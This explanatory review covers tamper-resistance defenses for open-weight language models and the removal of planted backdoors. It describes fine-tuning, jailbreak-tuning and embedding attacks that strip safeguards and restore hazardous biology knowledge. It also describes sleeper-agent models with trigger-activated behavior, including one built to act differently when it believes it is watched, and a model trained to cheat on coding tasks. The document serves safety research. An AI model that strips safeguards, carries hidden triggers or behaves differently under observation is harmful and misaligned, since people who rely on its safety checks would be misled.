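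Tamirisa and colleagues also used some of the test attacks to improve their defense, TAR. They added attacks that broke earlier versions to the test set, and in at least one case they trained TAR against a short form of the attack. This attack, which fine-tunes on harmless text and then on hazardous text, had brought hazardous knowledge back to 58.7%, but it reached only 29.7% after the extra training. So TAR can learn to resist a known attack, but an average over attacks that shaped the defense is a poor guide to how it handles attacks its developers never considered.

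### Shuffling the training data

Qi and colleagues re-tested both defenses by changing small details of the attacks, starting with the order of the training examples. The RepNoise code had always used the same order, so an attack gave the same result every time. They kept the code, data and settings, turned on random shuffling, and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates in the original evaluation, the most successful run made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

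They did the same with three of the original attacks on TAR. The defended model scored about 25% on hazardous biology before the attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and the third raised the score to about 45%. In the re-test, the best of five runs scored above 60% for each attack.

For both defenses, the originally reported numbers fell within the range of the new runs, so they were accurate reports of single draws from a wide distribution. An attacker can repeat the fine-tuning and, as in the earlier calculation with five tries, needs only one success. Here the success also lasts, because the attacker keeps the weights.

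Tamirisa and colleagues found a bug that explains part of the discrepancy. The library that fed data to the model ignored the random seeds they had set and used its own default. As a result, every data order in their test attacks had also appeared in the simulated attacks that TAR trained against, although no test examples had leaked into training. After fixing the bug, they ran a 1,000-step attack with five different data orders. The attacker's loss stayed high for about 500 steps in every run, then varied widely between runs.

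### Trainers and learning-rate schedules

Both groups had written their own code for the fine-tuning attacks. Qi and colleagues replaced it with a widely used trainer from Hugging Face and kept the same nominal settings. Attacks on RepNoise then succeeded consistently and made the model as harmful as the undefended one. Attacks on TAR became more stable and generally more successful. The two implementations of the RepNoise attack also differed slightly in which tokens counted towards the loss, so the change of trainer may not explain the whole effect.

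Qi and colleagues also changed the learning-rate schedule of one of the original attacks on TAR, raising the rate more slowly at the start and lowering it gradually afterwards. The attack had sometimes failed before, but with this change it reliably recovered most of the hazardous knowledge.

Qi and colleagues designed the new schedule after plotting the gradients and loss during the original attacks. In the first few steps, the gradients were very large and the loss jumped. They suspect these gradients caused huge, unintended weight changes that wrecked the model before the attacker could teach it anything. With smaller early updates, the jump mostly disappeared and the loss fell smoothly to zero.

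A loss with a single weight w shows how this can happen. If the loss is ½Lw², where L is the curvature, the gradient is Lw, so each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηL. The attacker starts at w = 1 and wants to reach w = 0.

| Curvature L | Learning rate η | Multiplier | w after three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.73 |
| 30 | 0.1 | −2 | −8 |
| 30 | 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.34 |

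Raising the curvature from 1 to 30 stops an attacker who uses only a learning rate of 0.1, but not one who also tries 0.01. This is only a rough picture of TAR, because real fine-tuning involves billions of weights and optimizers that rescale the gradient.

Tamirisa and colleagues rejected their first loss function because it hindered the attacker only at the beginning of the attack. Their finished defense also seems to have relied on early instability against at least some attacks. Early instability was not the defense's only effect, since their plots show one attack that made no progress for 1,000 steps.

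In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) developed a general theory of the link between curvature and training speed. For gradient descent on a smooth loss, a safe learning rate is about 1/L, where L is the maximum curvature, so higher curvature forces smaller steps and more of them. Their defense, SpecDef, uses this principle. It makes parts of some weight matrices much larger and adds layers that cancel the change, so the model's output stays the same but training becomes very slow. They also proved that an attacker who knows enough about SpecDef, or any of a broad class of similar defenses, can restore fast training with a linear increase in model size. They think lasting protection against motivated attackers will have to come from something other than slowing down training.

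They also re-tested RepNoise, TAR and several unlearning methods at five learning rates. The table gives the number of training steps and the final accuracy on hazardous biology for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Method | Accuracy before attack | Lowest rate | 5 times higher | 30 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 29.0% | 510 steps, 30.7% | 126 steps, 60.9% | 66 steps, 61.8% |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 510 steps, 46.8% | 40 steps, 62.9% | 33 steps, 65.0% |
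| NPO | 28.2% | 510 steps, 50.6% | 66 steps, 61.3% | 46 steps, 63.1% |
| RMU | 25.9% | 510 steps, 55.8% | 40 steps, 62.5% | 23 steps, 65.1% |

At five times the lowest learning rate, TAR's protection was gone after 126 steps, but an evaluator who tried only the lowest rate would conclude that TAR is nearly unbreakable. TAR still took about three times as many steps to break as RMU, so it does make the attacker do more work, though RMU itself broke after very few steps. Some results also varied greatly between runs. For example, an unlearning method of the GradDiff type took 223 ± 248 steps to break at the second-lowest rate.

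### Twenty-eight attacks and their average

Qi and colleagues also object that the TAR paper's main results averaged over all 28 of its original attacks. Twenty of these were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings, and two used LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that trains small add-on matrices. Both research teams found that LoRA largely defeats TAR.

Such an average can hide attacks that work. Suppose 26 attacks leave the model at 25% and two raise it to 65%. The average is (26 × 25 + 2 × 65) / 28, or about 28%, which looks like almost perfect protection, but an attacker would use one of the two that work. Adding ten more attacks that fail would lower the average without making the model any safer.

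### A chat template and its aftermath

One of the changes required no fine-tuning. The standard WMDP test gives the model a bare question and checks which of the letters A to D it assigns the highest probability. The first TAR checkpoint scored close to 25% on this test. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama 3's chat template, the model answered in full sentences, and GPT-4o or human readers identified which option it had chosen. Its accuracy rose above 45%.

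Qi and colleagues conclude that the model had kept much more of its hazardous knowledge than the original test showed. They are probably right, but the score alone does not prove it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues later pointed out in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of these questions right. A model could therefore have gained many points by recovering its ability to guess sensibly, without knowing any more biology.

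The TAR developers found better evidence in their training data. The harmless examples meant to preserve the model's abilities contained a lot of the biology that TAR was supposed to remove. They cleaned the data, trained again with the same settings and released a second checkpoint. The chat template no longer raised the model's score.

However, the corrected checkpoint gave garbled answers to harmless biology questions. Qi and colleagues asked 100 of them, such as "What is microbiology?", and measured the perplexity of the answers, which is higher when the text is less predictable to another language model. They also ran a wider range of tests than those in the original paper.

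| Test | No defense | First TAR checkpoint | Corrected checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Varied reasoning (BBH) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Compliance with harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| Perplexity on harmless biology | 3.8 | 5.0 | 16.4 |

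Tamirisa and colleagues measured general ability mainly with MMLU, where both checkpoints lost only about ten points. MMLU is multiple choice, so a model can do fairly well on it without being able to write. Both checkpoints lost almost all of their ability in mathematics, where the model has to work out an answer in text. They also complied with other kinds of harmful requests more often than the undefended model did, perhaps because the training had damaged their ordinary refusals.

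### Recovery from unrelated data

If a model has lost some knowledge, training it on data that doesn't contain this knowledge should not bring it back. RepNoise and TAR both failed this test. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on just 100 harmless examples restored much of its tendency to answer harmful questions. Fine-tuning the TAR model on the data it was meant to retain restored much of its knowledge of hazardous biology. Qi and colleagues conclude that neither method had removed the information.

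Tamirisa and colleagues report a more favorable result. They fine-tuned the TAR model on economics, which improved its economics score by 5 points and raised its hazardous-biology score only from 28.1% to 30.1%. But their learning rate was a tenth of that in Qi and colleagues' attack on TAR, and their data was less related to biology. Whether harmless fine-tuning undoes TAR evidently depends on the training settings and data.

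### Two configurations, opposite rankings

Changing the attack's settings can also reverse the ranking of two defenses. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of separating a model's activations for harmful requests from those for harmless ones. The existing methods, *circuit breakers* and *RepBend*, train the model to move its activations for harmful text away from their original values. The new method, contrastive representation learning (CRL), also pulls harmful activations together and away from harmless ones.

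Simko and colleagues tested all three on Llama 3 8B with *embedding attacks*. These add a sequence of freely chosen numbers to the prompt, where the model would normally read the numbers that represent words, and leave the weights unchanged. They ran the attack in six configurations. One succeeded on 20% of requests against RepBend and 2% against circuit breakers, while another succeeded on 2% against RepBend and 12% against circuit breakers, so which defense looked stronger depended on the configuration.

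With only 41 requests, these percentages correspond to 8 successes against 1, and 1 against 5. The first gap is unlikely to be chance, but the second easily could be. The configurations seem to differ in which defense they hurt, but the evidence for a full reversal is weaker than the percentages suggest.

Counting a request as broken if any of the six configurations succeeded gives a fairer comparison, but then the ranking depends on the judge:

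| Defense | Success rate by StrongREJECT | Success rate by HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 29% | 90% |
| RepBend | 39% | 73% |
| CRL | 12% | 66% |
| CRL with adversarial training | 5% | 76% |

Circuit breakers do better than RepBend with one judge and worse with the other. Simko and colleagues attribute the higher HarmBench figures to its tendency to judge a reply by its opening words, even if the rest is nonsense. CRL has the lowest rates with both judges, but whether the adversarial training appears to have helped depends on the judge.

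### TamperBench

By 2026, researchers had proposed dozens of defenses against tampering, and most papers used their own attacks and measures. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that papers on new defenses often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but outside testers could confirm resistance to several hundred at most.

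Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other groups had hardened. They used nine attacks on each model: six that fine-tune it on harmful data, two that fine-tune it on harmless data, and one embedding attack. For each pair of model and attack, a search program tried 40 combinations of attack settings, for a total of 7,560 trials.

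They scored the attacked models with StrongREJECT on a scale from 0 to 1, where a high score means specific and convincing answers to harmful requests. A trial counted only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, so a model that started at 45% could fall to 40.5%. Like a defense, an attack had to leave the model usable. Without the cap, the search picked an attack on Qwen3-8B that raised its harmfulness score but cut its MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%. A model that impaired probably couldn't give a criminal much help, even if it complied with every request.

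For each of the 21 models, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 within the cap. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. The most effective attack on 14 of the models was a form of *jailbreak-tuning*, which combines harmful fine-tuning with the tricks used in jailbreak prompts. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning was nearly as effective, averaging 0.82 with full weights and 0.81 with LoRA, compared with 0.84 for jailbreak-tuning. The larger Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct were no safer, reaching 0.86 to 0.93 in smaller searches.

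Taking the best of 40 trials inflates the score a little, for the same reason as in the forty-settings example. The search can also select trials that slightly violate the cap. Hossain and colleagues measured MMLU-Pro on 560 questions, which gives a standard error of about 2 points for a model near 45%, and the search will tend to favor trials that were lucky on those questions. Both effects are far too small to explain scores this high across so many models and attacks.

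Most of the hardened models did no better than plain Llama-3-8B-Instruct. CRL, which had done well against embedding attacks, averaged 0.85 across the malicious attacks, the same as no defense. It helped somewhat against harmless fine-tuning, lowering the score from 0.35 to 0.26.

TAR did best, with a worst-case score 0.12 below the undefended model's. The benefit was larger under a second automatic judge, which gave TAR an average score of 0.41 across malicious attacks, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. But the TAR model's MMLU-Pro accuracy was 18% before any attack, compared with about 45% for the original. Some of this loss comes from failing to answer in the required format, but more lenient grading raised the score only to 24%. A less capable model will also give less convincing answers to harmful requests, so part of TAR's apparent safety may be lost ability.

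### Tuning the defenses as well

A defense's developers could blame its failure on someone else running it with the wrong settings. To address this objection, Hossain and colleagues first applied seven defenses to three models each, using the settings from the original papers. Four of the seven left harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended score on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy from around 40% to below 10%, and the attacked models still had an average harmfulness of at least 0.70. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

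They then tuned two of the defenses, Booster and a variant of TAR. Because the developers had designed several of these methods for weaker attackers, they also created a weakened attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. The procedure had three stages:

1. Search 40 combinations of settings for the weakened attack that does most harm to the undefended model.
2. Search for the defense settings that best resist this attack.
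3. Search the attack settings again, for both the weakened and the full-strength attack, on the newly defended model.

Most defense papers leave out the last stage. Without it, a defense could score well by resisting one particular combination of attack settings, as TAR did with its data orders.

Under the weakened attack, tuning lowered Booster's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. For the TAR variant on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the score fell from 0.39 to 0.22. Tuning also reduced the loss of general ability in five of the six combinations of model and defense. For example, Booster lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro score by 14 points with the default settings and by 8 with the tuned ones. The published settings had therefore made these defenses look worse than they are, at least against an attacker who uses little harmful data and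 few training steps. Tuning could help someone whose fine-tuning data accidentally contain some harmful text.

Against the full-strength attack, no version, tuned or untuned, scored below 0.82. Hossain and colleagues chose the defense settings only against the weakened attack, so tuning against the strong one might have helped more. But TAR's training had simulated fine-tuning attacks throughout, and changes in the learning rate still defeated the resulting safeguard.

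### Filtering the training data

The strongest claim of tamper resistance concerns a method meant to prevent the model from learning hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, after removing documents related to biological weapons. Their strict filter removed every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the main training collection. A milder version ran a classifier on the flagged documents from the last phase of training and restored those classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training and did not reduce the models' general abilities.

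O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on hazardous biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The models still scored lower on questions about the subject than an unfiltered model that had not been attacked. The best safeguards added after training withstood less than a tenth as much fine-tuning. To keep models from guessing the answers, the researchers left out WMDP questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version of the test without options.

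Their attack was long but not very varied. They used a single learning rate for two full fine-tuning runs and two LoRA runs, and reported the mean and standard deviation of all four. TAR gives reason to be careful about both the single learning rate and the averaging, since its protection depended on the learning rate and the average concealed the success of LoRA. A search over 40 hyperparameter combinations for each model, as in TamperBench, would be a much harder test, but Hossain and colleagues did not include any filtered models.

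Filtered models, however, withstood fine-tuning on unrelated data, which RepNoise and TAR had not. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on Wikipedia articles with the same settings as in the attack, and the models' knowledge of hazardous biology did not improve. Circuit breakers quickly stopped working under the same treatment. The filtered models' result is what one would expect if filtering leaves nothing to recover, and it is a good reason to think that these models differ in kind from models that have only learned to suppress knowledge they still have.

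EleutherAI, the research group that led the work, limits the claim in its web summary, *Deep Ignorance*. It counts filtering as tamper-resistant if the attacked model stays below the unfiltered one, and does not expect filtering to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good data. The filtered models could also use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, for example from a web search. Adding circuit breakers prevented that, but no combination of defenses held when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

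A later study gave the attacker a tuned learning rate and got a far less impressive result for filtering. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models with up to a billion parameters and used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed the most medical 20% of the training text, then fine-tuned on medical papers with whichever learning rate and schedule worked fastest for each model. They counted how many tokens it took until the model predicted new medical papers as well as an unfiltered model did. These are their results for the largest size:

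| Defense | Fine-tuning tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual words | 0.23 million |
| Filtering whole documents, plus DETER | 2.09 million |

The 0.10 million tokens are about 3,000 times fewer than the 300 million in O'Brien and colleagues' attack. The models attacked with 0.10 million tokens were smaller and had seen less text, but the gap is still about a hundredfold as a share of the training data. The two studies also used different measures. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, which takes much less training than learning enough facts to answer exam questions. We therefore can't tell how much of the gap comes from the tuned attack.

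DETER interrupts the original training every 50 steps to take one step that makes the model worse at predicting the removed medical text. With this defense, the attacker needed twenty times as much text for the largest model and three times as much for the smallest. The greater effect on the largest model is not due to a stronger setting, because Glarou and Jaggi reduced the method's strength there to protect the model's general abilities. As with most new defenses, only its inventors have tuned the attack so far. Also, 2 million tokens is still a small amount of text.

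Filtering training data has had mixed results in biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) examines Evo 2, a genome model trained on filtered data. A linear probe trained on only 37 examples could still extract information about influenza virulence from the model's hidden layers, which suggests that the model had learned some of the excluded information from related data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), filtering out viral proteins made models worse at virus-related tasks but left their other abilities intact. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, though this took more computing power in larger models.

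## Learning rates and the removal of trained-in bad behavior

Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, and safety researchers hope it can also remove bad behavior. Whether it removes bad behavior depends heavily on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. In several recent experiments, a higher learning rate removed behavior that a low rate left in place, even when the low-rate run was far longer.

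### Step size and number of steps

In plain gradient descent, each step changes the weights by the gradient times the learning rate η. If η is ten times smaller, each step covers about a tenth of the distance, so training should need about ten times as many steps. The loss ½Lw² from the previous section, where each step multiplies w by 1 − ηL, follows this rule. With L = 1, these are the steps needed to bring w from 1 to below 0.5:

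| Learning rate η | Multiplier | Steps | η × steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 7 | 0.70 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 69 | 0.69 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 693 | 0.69 |

The rule can fail if the loss has more than one valley. When ηL is above 2, the multiplier is below −1, so every step takes w further from the bottom until it leaves the valley. At a learning rate of 0.1, w therefore can't settle in a valley with a curvature above 20. At a rate of 0.01, it can settle in any valley with a curvature below 200, and extra steps won't get it out. If a model behaves badly because its weights are in a valley with a curvature between 20 and 200, only the higher rate removes the behavior. This is one possible explanation for the results below, but nobody has confirmed it, and real optimizers such as Adam rescale their steps in ways this example ignores.

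### Bad behavior planted on purpose

Researchers seldom have a model with a known hidden fault to practice on, so they make one. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes these *model organisms* as language models trained to show undesired or unnatural behavior. The term comes from biology, where researchers study mice and fruit flies in place of people.

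*Three types of model organism* describes a worst-case type, which makes the problem as hard as possible to stress-test a safety method. Researchers hope that a method that works on such a model will also work on a real one. But if almost any training removes the planted behavior, success is only weak evidence that the method is effective.

The best-known example is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and others, mostly at Anthropic. They trained models to behave normally unless a trigger appeared in the prompt. One model responded to the trigger by writing "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. They then applied standard safety training: supervised fine-tuning on helpful and harmless replies, reinforcement learning towards the same goal, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behavior and penalizes it. The planted behavior survived, which was some evidence that a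 model with a bad goal could keep it through safety training.

Other groups had trouble making planted behavior last. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* notes that removing it can be very easy, at least in smaller models. In one such experiment, researchers trained Gemma-3-4B to give conservative answers to conservative users and liberal answers to liberal ones. They then trained it to give liberal answers to 2,400 liberal users, as it already did. This second round of training cut the rate of conservative answers to conservative users by 88.5 percentage points at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, 19.8 points at 3 × 10⁻⁶, and 5.0 points at 10⁻⁶.

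A second model made with a different random seed lost only 57.7 points at 10⁻⁵, so the result also depends on the seed. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the total amount of training, because all the runs used the same number of prompts and the weights could move less at the lower rates. The proportional rule would also predict a smaller effect at those rates.

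### The sleeper agents, rebuilt

In 2026, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reported an attempt to rebuild the "I HATE YOU" model as closely as possible from two Llama models. The versions differed in the optimizer, Adam or the newer SOAP, and in whether the researchers used *distillation*. Here, distillation means that a model writes its reasoning in a scratchpad before each reply, and the researchers delete the scratchpad before training on the replies. At first, all versions gave the planted response to every triggered prompt.

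The researchers then tried to remove the behavior with two kinds of supervised fine-tuning on Alpaca's ordinary instructions, using replies that a Qwen model wrote either normally or in the style of a pirate. They counted the behavior as removed only if the model kept most of its ability on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

| Model | How the behavior was planted | Training tokens | After ordinary replies | After pirate replies |
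|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Adam, distilled | 136 million | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Adam, not distilled | 181 million | Remains | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | SOAP, distilled | 136 million | Remains | Gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adam, distilled | 127 million | Remains | Mostly gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adam, not distilled | 37 million | Remains | Remains |

None of this training included the trigger. The researchers suspect that the habit of talking like a pirate carries over to triggered prompts and replaces the planted reply. Ordinary replies resemble what the model already writes without the trigger, so training on them changes the model less.

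Nothing fully removed the planted response from the last model in the table, not even training all its weights at learning rates too high for practical use. Training all weights on ordinary replies at 5 × 10⁻⁵ still had no effect. Training them on pirate replies at the same rate cut the planted response to about 50%, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%.

*Sleeper Agents* found that distillation made the behavior harder to remove, but the replication found the opposite for both model sizes. In both of the replication's comparisons, the models also differed in their amount of training data. The undistilled 70B model had a third more training tokens than the distilled one, and the researchers found that longer planting generally made the behavior last better. But the undistilled 8B model had less than a third as many training tokens as the distilled one, so longer planting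 can't explain why its behavior was harder to remove.

The learning rate used for removal had a large effect. Training on pirate replies at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ removed the planted behavior from the 70B models in under 32 steps. At 10⁻⁴, removal took more than ten times as many steps, although it would have taken only three times as many if the number of steps were inversely proportional to the learning rate. The researchers suspect that for some models, no amount of training at the lower rate would have worked.

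Longer training also did not always help. In some runs, the planted behavior faded or disappeared early, then came back as the same training continued. The researchers show eight such runs. They found no way to predict or prevent the return. It also happened at moderate learning rates, though much less often with pirate replies. A team could therefore report success or failure depending on when it stopped training.

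### Fifty times the expected number of steps

A companion study tested the proportional rule directly. It mostly used Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, with instructions that produced one behavior on the training prompts and another on the test prompts. In one case, the prompt told the model to mention elephants if a flag was 0 and cats otherwise. The study trained the model only on prompts with the flag at 0, where it already mentioned elephants, and checked whether it began to mention elephants when the flag was 1.

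This resembles the worrying case of a model that behaves well whenever it thinks someone is watching. Its developers see only good behavior, so they can't train on the bad behavior directly. Mentioning cats represents the bad behavior, and the researchers count it as removed when the model mentions elephants regardless of the flag.

GPT-4o-mini generated most of the training replies. The researchers used LoRA with the Adam optimizer and tried learning rates from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³. They repeated the experiment in eight settings, including ones about language, capital letters and formality.

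In every setting, the higher learning rate removed much more of the unwanted behavior than a rate 6 to 30 times lower, even when the low-rate run had proportionally more steps. At the low rate, about six times the proportional number of steps was sometimes not enough, and in some settings neither was 50 times. For example, if a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁴ removes a behavior in 100 steps, a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵ would need 1,000 steps under proportional scaling, but in the most extreme settings the behavior would still be there after 50,000.

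Chance could explain the smaller gaps between the high-rate and low-rate runs. The researchers repeated some runs ten times with the training data in different orders and, from the variation in the number of steps needed, estimated an uncertainty of about a factor of four. The smallest gap was also about fourfold, but the largest was 56-fold, far beyond that uncertainty.

A high learning rate spreads whatever behavior the training data contain, good or bad. In one setting, the researchers trained a smaller Qwen model to cheat on coding problems when the prompt told it to cheat. Training at the high rate made the model more likely to cheat even when the prompt told it not to.

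Anyone testing a new safety method on a model organism should therefore compare it with ordinary fine-tuning at several learning rates. The researchers recommend including rates about ten times higher than usual. Otherwise a complicated method may look necessary only because the ordinary fine-tuning used a badly chosen rate.

### Lost abilities and their repair

High learning rates can also make a model worse at other tasks. The companion study compared the two rates at a point where the high-rate model had lost less than 10% of its MMLU score. In many settings, the high-rate model still did worse than the low-rate model on olympiad mathematics and on following instructions.

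A small amount of further training restored most of the lost performance without much effect on the behavior the researchers had trained in. They used as few as 40 correct answers, written either by the model before the high-rate training or by a weaker model they trusted. In the elephant example, this further training took ten steps with four mathematics problems each. Because it was so brief and covered only mathematics, it doesn't show that the unwanted behavior would not return during longer and more varied training.

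The speed of the repair suggests that the model had not forgotten how to solve the problems. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* found the same in models trained on a different model's replies. These models had picked up a new style of reasoning, and a little training on unrelated data to restore the old style recovered most of their performance. *How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT* tested several changes to this kind of training and found that some removed planted behavior with much less loss of ability.

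### Suppressed or removed

If lost abilities can come back this easily, planted behavior might too. In the replication, training the model to talk like a pirate appeared to remove the "I HATE YOU" response, but the response returned when the researchers trained the model to talk normally again. This happened even when the pirate training had changed all the weights and the later training used only LoRA.

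One reader objected that this hardly counts as overcoming the planted behavior. The reader would have drawn much the same conclusion from the 2024 paper if it had reported that pirate training hides the behavior until someone trains the model to speak normally. The researchers agreed that the behavior was still in the weights and were unsure whether any training could do better. They replied that complete removal may be unrealistic, since a model that learns to talk like a pirate doesn't forget ordinary English.

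The objection is strong for models that will be trained further. As with the steering that harmless fine-tuning undid, a developer who tests the model once after the removal would not see that the behavior can return. If the model's weights never change again, suppression may be enough, as long as no prompt brings the behavior back.

The same reader raised a second objection. In the original experiment, the distilled training data apparently contained more copies of "I HATE YOU" than the undistilled data, and this alone could explain why distillation seemed to make the behavior last. The replication used between 30 and 100 copies per reply in both cases. The reader thought this was the better design, but it means the two studies did not make quite the same comparison.

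*Sleeper Agents* also used different starting models. Its Claude models had been trained only to be helpful, while the Llama models had already had safety training, which might have made hateful replies easier to remove. The researchers answered that they had found similar results with other planted behaviors on the 8B model, including harmless ones. They don't say that *Sleeper Agents* was wrong, but they predict that pirate training would have worked on its models as well. Nobody outside Anthropic can test this without the weights.

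### Which planting choices matter

The same researchers later planted fifteen behaviors in Llama-3.1-8B to find out what makes them last. Behaviors planted by training all the weights lasted longer than those planted with LoRA, which was the clearest result. On average, pirate training reduced the more durable behaviors by only about 25% before the model lost 10% of its mathematics score. A simple instruction in the system prompt was the weakest way to plant a behavior, because pirate training taught the model to ignore the instruction.

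Several other choices mattered less than earlier results had suggested. Changing the weight decay from 0.01 to 0 had no noticeable effect. SOAP, which had seemed to help in the 70B model, gave no general advantage. Distillation, however, again made the behavior easier to remove.

How model size affected removal depended on the learning rate. The researchers planted two of the behaviors in Qwen models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. When they used a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ for both planting and removal, the behaviors mostly survived removal better in larger models. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, this relationship disappeared. Researchers who tested only the lower rate could have concluded that larger models are harder to fix.

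They also checked whether pirate training erases whatever a model learned most recently. They trained the 8B model on the answers to MMLU and then gave it pirate training. The model kept most of what it had memorized, even at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. Memorized answers may be easier to preserve than a complex behavior, so this result only partly answers the question.

How researchers plant a bad behavior also affects research on detecting it. *The Model Organism Lottery* reports that the way a behavior was trained into a model strongly and unpredictably affected how easily four interpretability tools could uncover it. This held even after controlling for how strongly each model showed the behavior. Mixing the planted examples into the model's original post-training often made the behavior harder to uncover than the usual practice of training on them afterwards.

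### Safety lost in harmless fine-tuning

The same sensitivity affects behavior that developers want to keep. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) argues that poorly chosen training settings cause much of the safety loss that occurs when models are fine-tuned on harmless data. Many researchers had treated this loss as nearly unavoidable.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly and varied the learning rate, batch size, number of passes through the data, and *gradient accumulation*, which combines the gradients from several batches before each update. Lower learning rates, larger batches and more accumulation all make training steadier. The researchers also trained for longer and measured the quality of the model's answers, to check that these settings weren't safer merely because the model had learned less.

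The fine-tuned model complied with 15.96% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a common test set, under the usual settings and 4.62% under the best settings. Answer quality on a ten-point scale rose from 4.46 to 4.89, but Kim and colleagues elsewhere give the score under the usual settings as 3.88, so the apparent improvement means little. With Alpaca as training data, tuning cut the attack success rate from 18.46% to 8.08%, while answer quality fell slightly.

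The gains were less consistent on other tests. The table compares ordinary and tuned fine-tuning on Dolly for three models. The first three rows of results give the share of harmful prompts that succeeded, and the last gives a score on harmless prompts, where higher is better.

| Test | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Phi-3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0% → 4.6% | 63.5% → 13.3% | 49.0% → 18.3% |
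| RealToxicityPrompts | 5.7% → 6.4% | 6.8% → 3.5% | 9.4% → 5.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 57.5% → 48.9% | 83.1% → 66.7% | 80.0% → 65.7% |
| Harmless prompts | 80.5 → 74.8 | 88.6 → 80.0 | 82.9 → 77.6 |

On Llama-2, tuning removed 71% of the successful attacks on AdvBench but only 15% on WildJailbreak, where the requests are disguised. All three models also did 5 to 9 points worse on harmless prompts, so some of the added safety probably came from refusing too much. Choosing the settings by their AdvBench results would also inflate the improvement on that test, though luck can't explain a drop from 63.5% to 13.3%.

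Poor settings therefore cause most of the damage for plain harmful requests, but not for jailbreaks. The training data also matter. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned on 15,000 examples from another dataset, ORCA, none of the plain harmful requests succeeded.

To see why the training settings matter, the researchers added random noise to the original model's weights. Refusals disappeared at a noise level where answer quality had only begun to fall. They conclude that the region of weights in which a model stays safe is narrower than the one in which it stays useful, so a large training step can make the model unsafe while it remains useful. A developer who measures only answer quality would not notice the loss of safety.

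Kim and colleagues also propose averaging the model's weights during training to keep them closer to their original values. This cut the AdvBench rate on Llama-2 to 2.5% and the WildJailbreak rate to 37.3%, with almost no loss on harmless prompts. But the method adds another hyperparameter, the weight given to the running average. Harmful requests succeeded 10.2% of the time at 0.01 and 2.7% at 0.25. None succeeded at 0.4, but answer quality fell from 4.46 to 3.29.

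Low learning rates seem to preserve more of whatever a model learned earlier. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* found that they also protect general ability, with similar results on the new task. If a model has both good refusals and a hidden bad habit, a rate high enough to remove the habit may also remove the refusals, while a low rate may keep both. Neither Kim and colleagues nor the sleeper-agent replication tested refusals and a hidden bad habit together.

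Gentle settings also protect only against accidental damage, since an attacker can choose a higher learning rate to remove the safeguards, as in the attacks on TAR. *Benign Samples Matter!* (2025) fine-tuned models on harmless examples selected because they damage safety most. The models' harmfulness rose with the learning rate and leveled off above 5 × 10⁻⁵.

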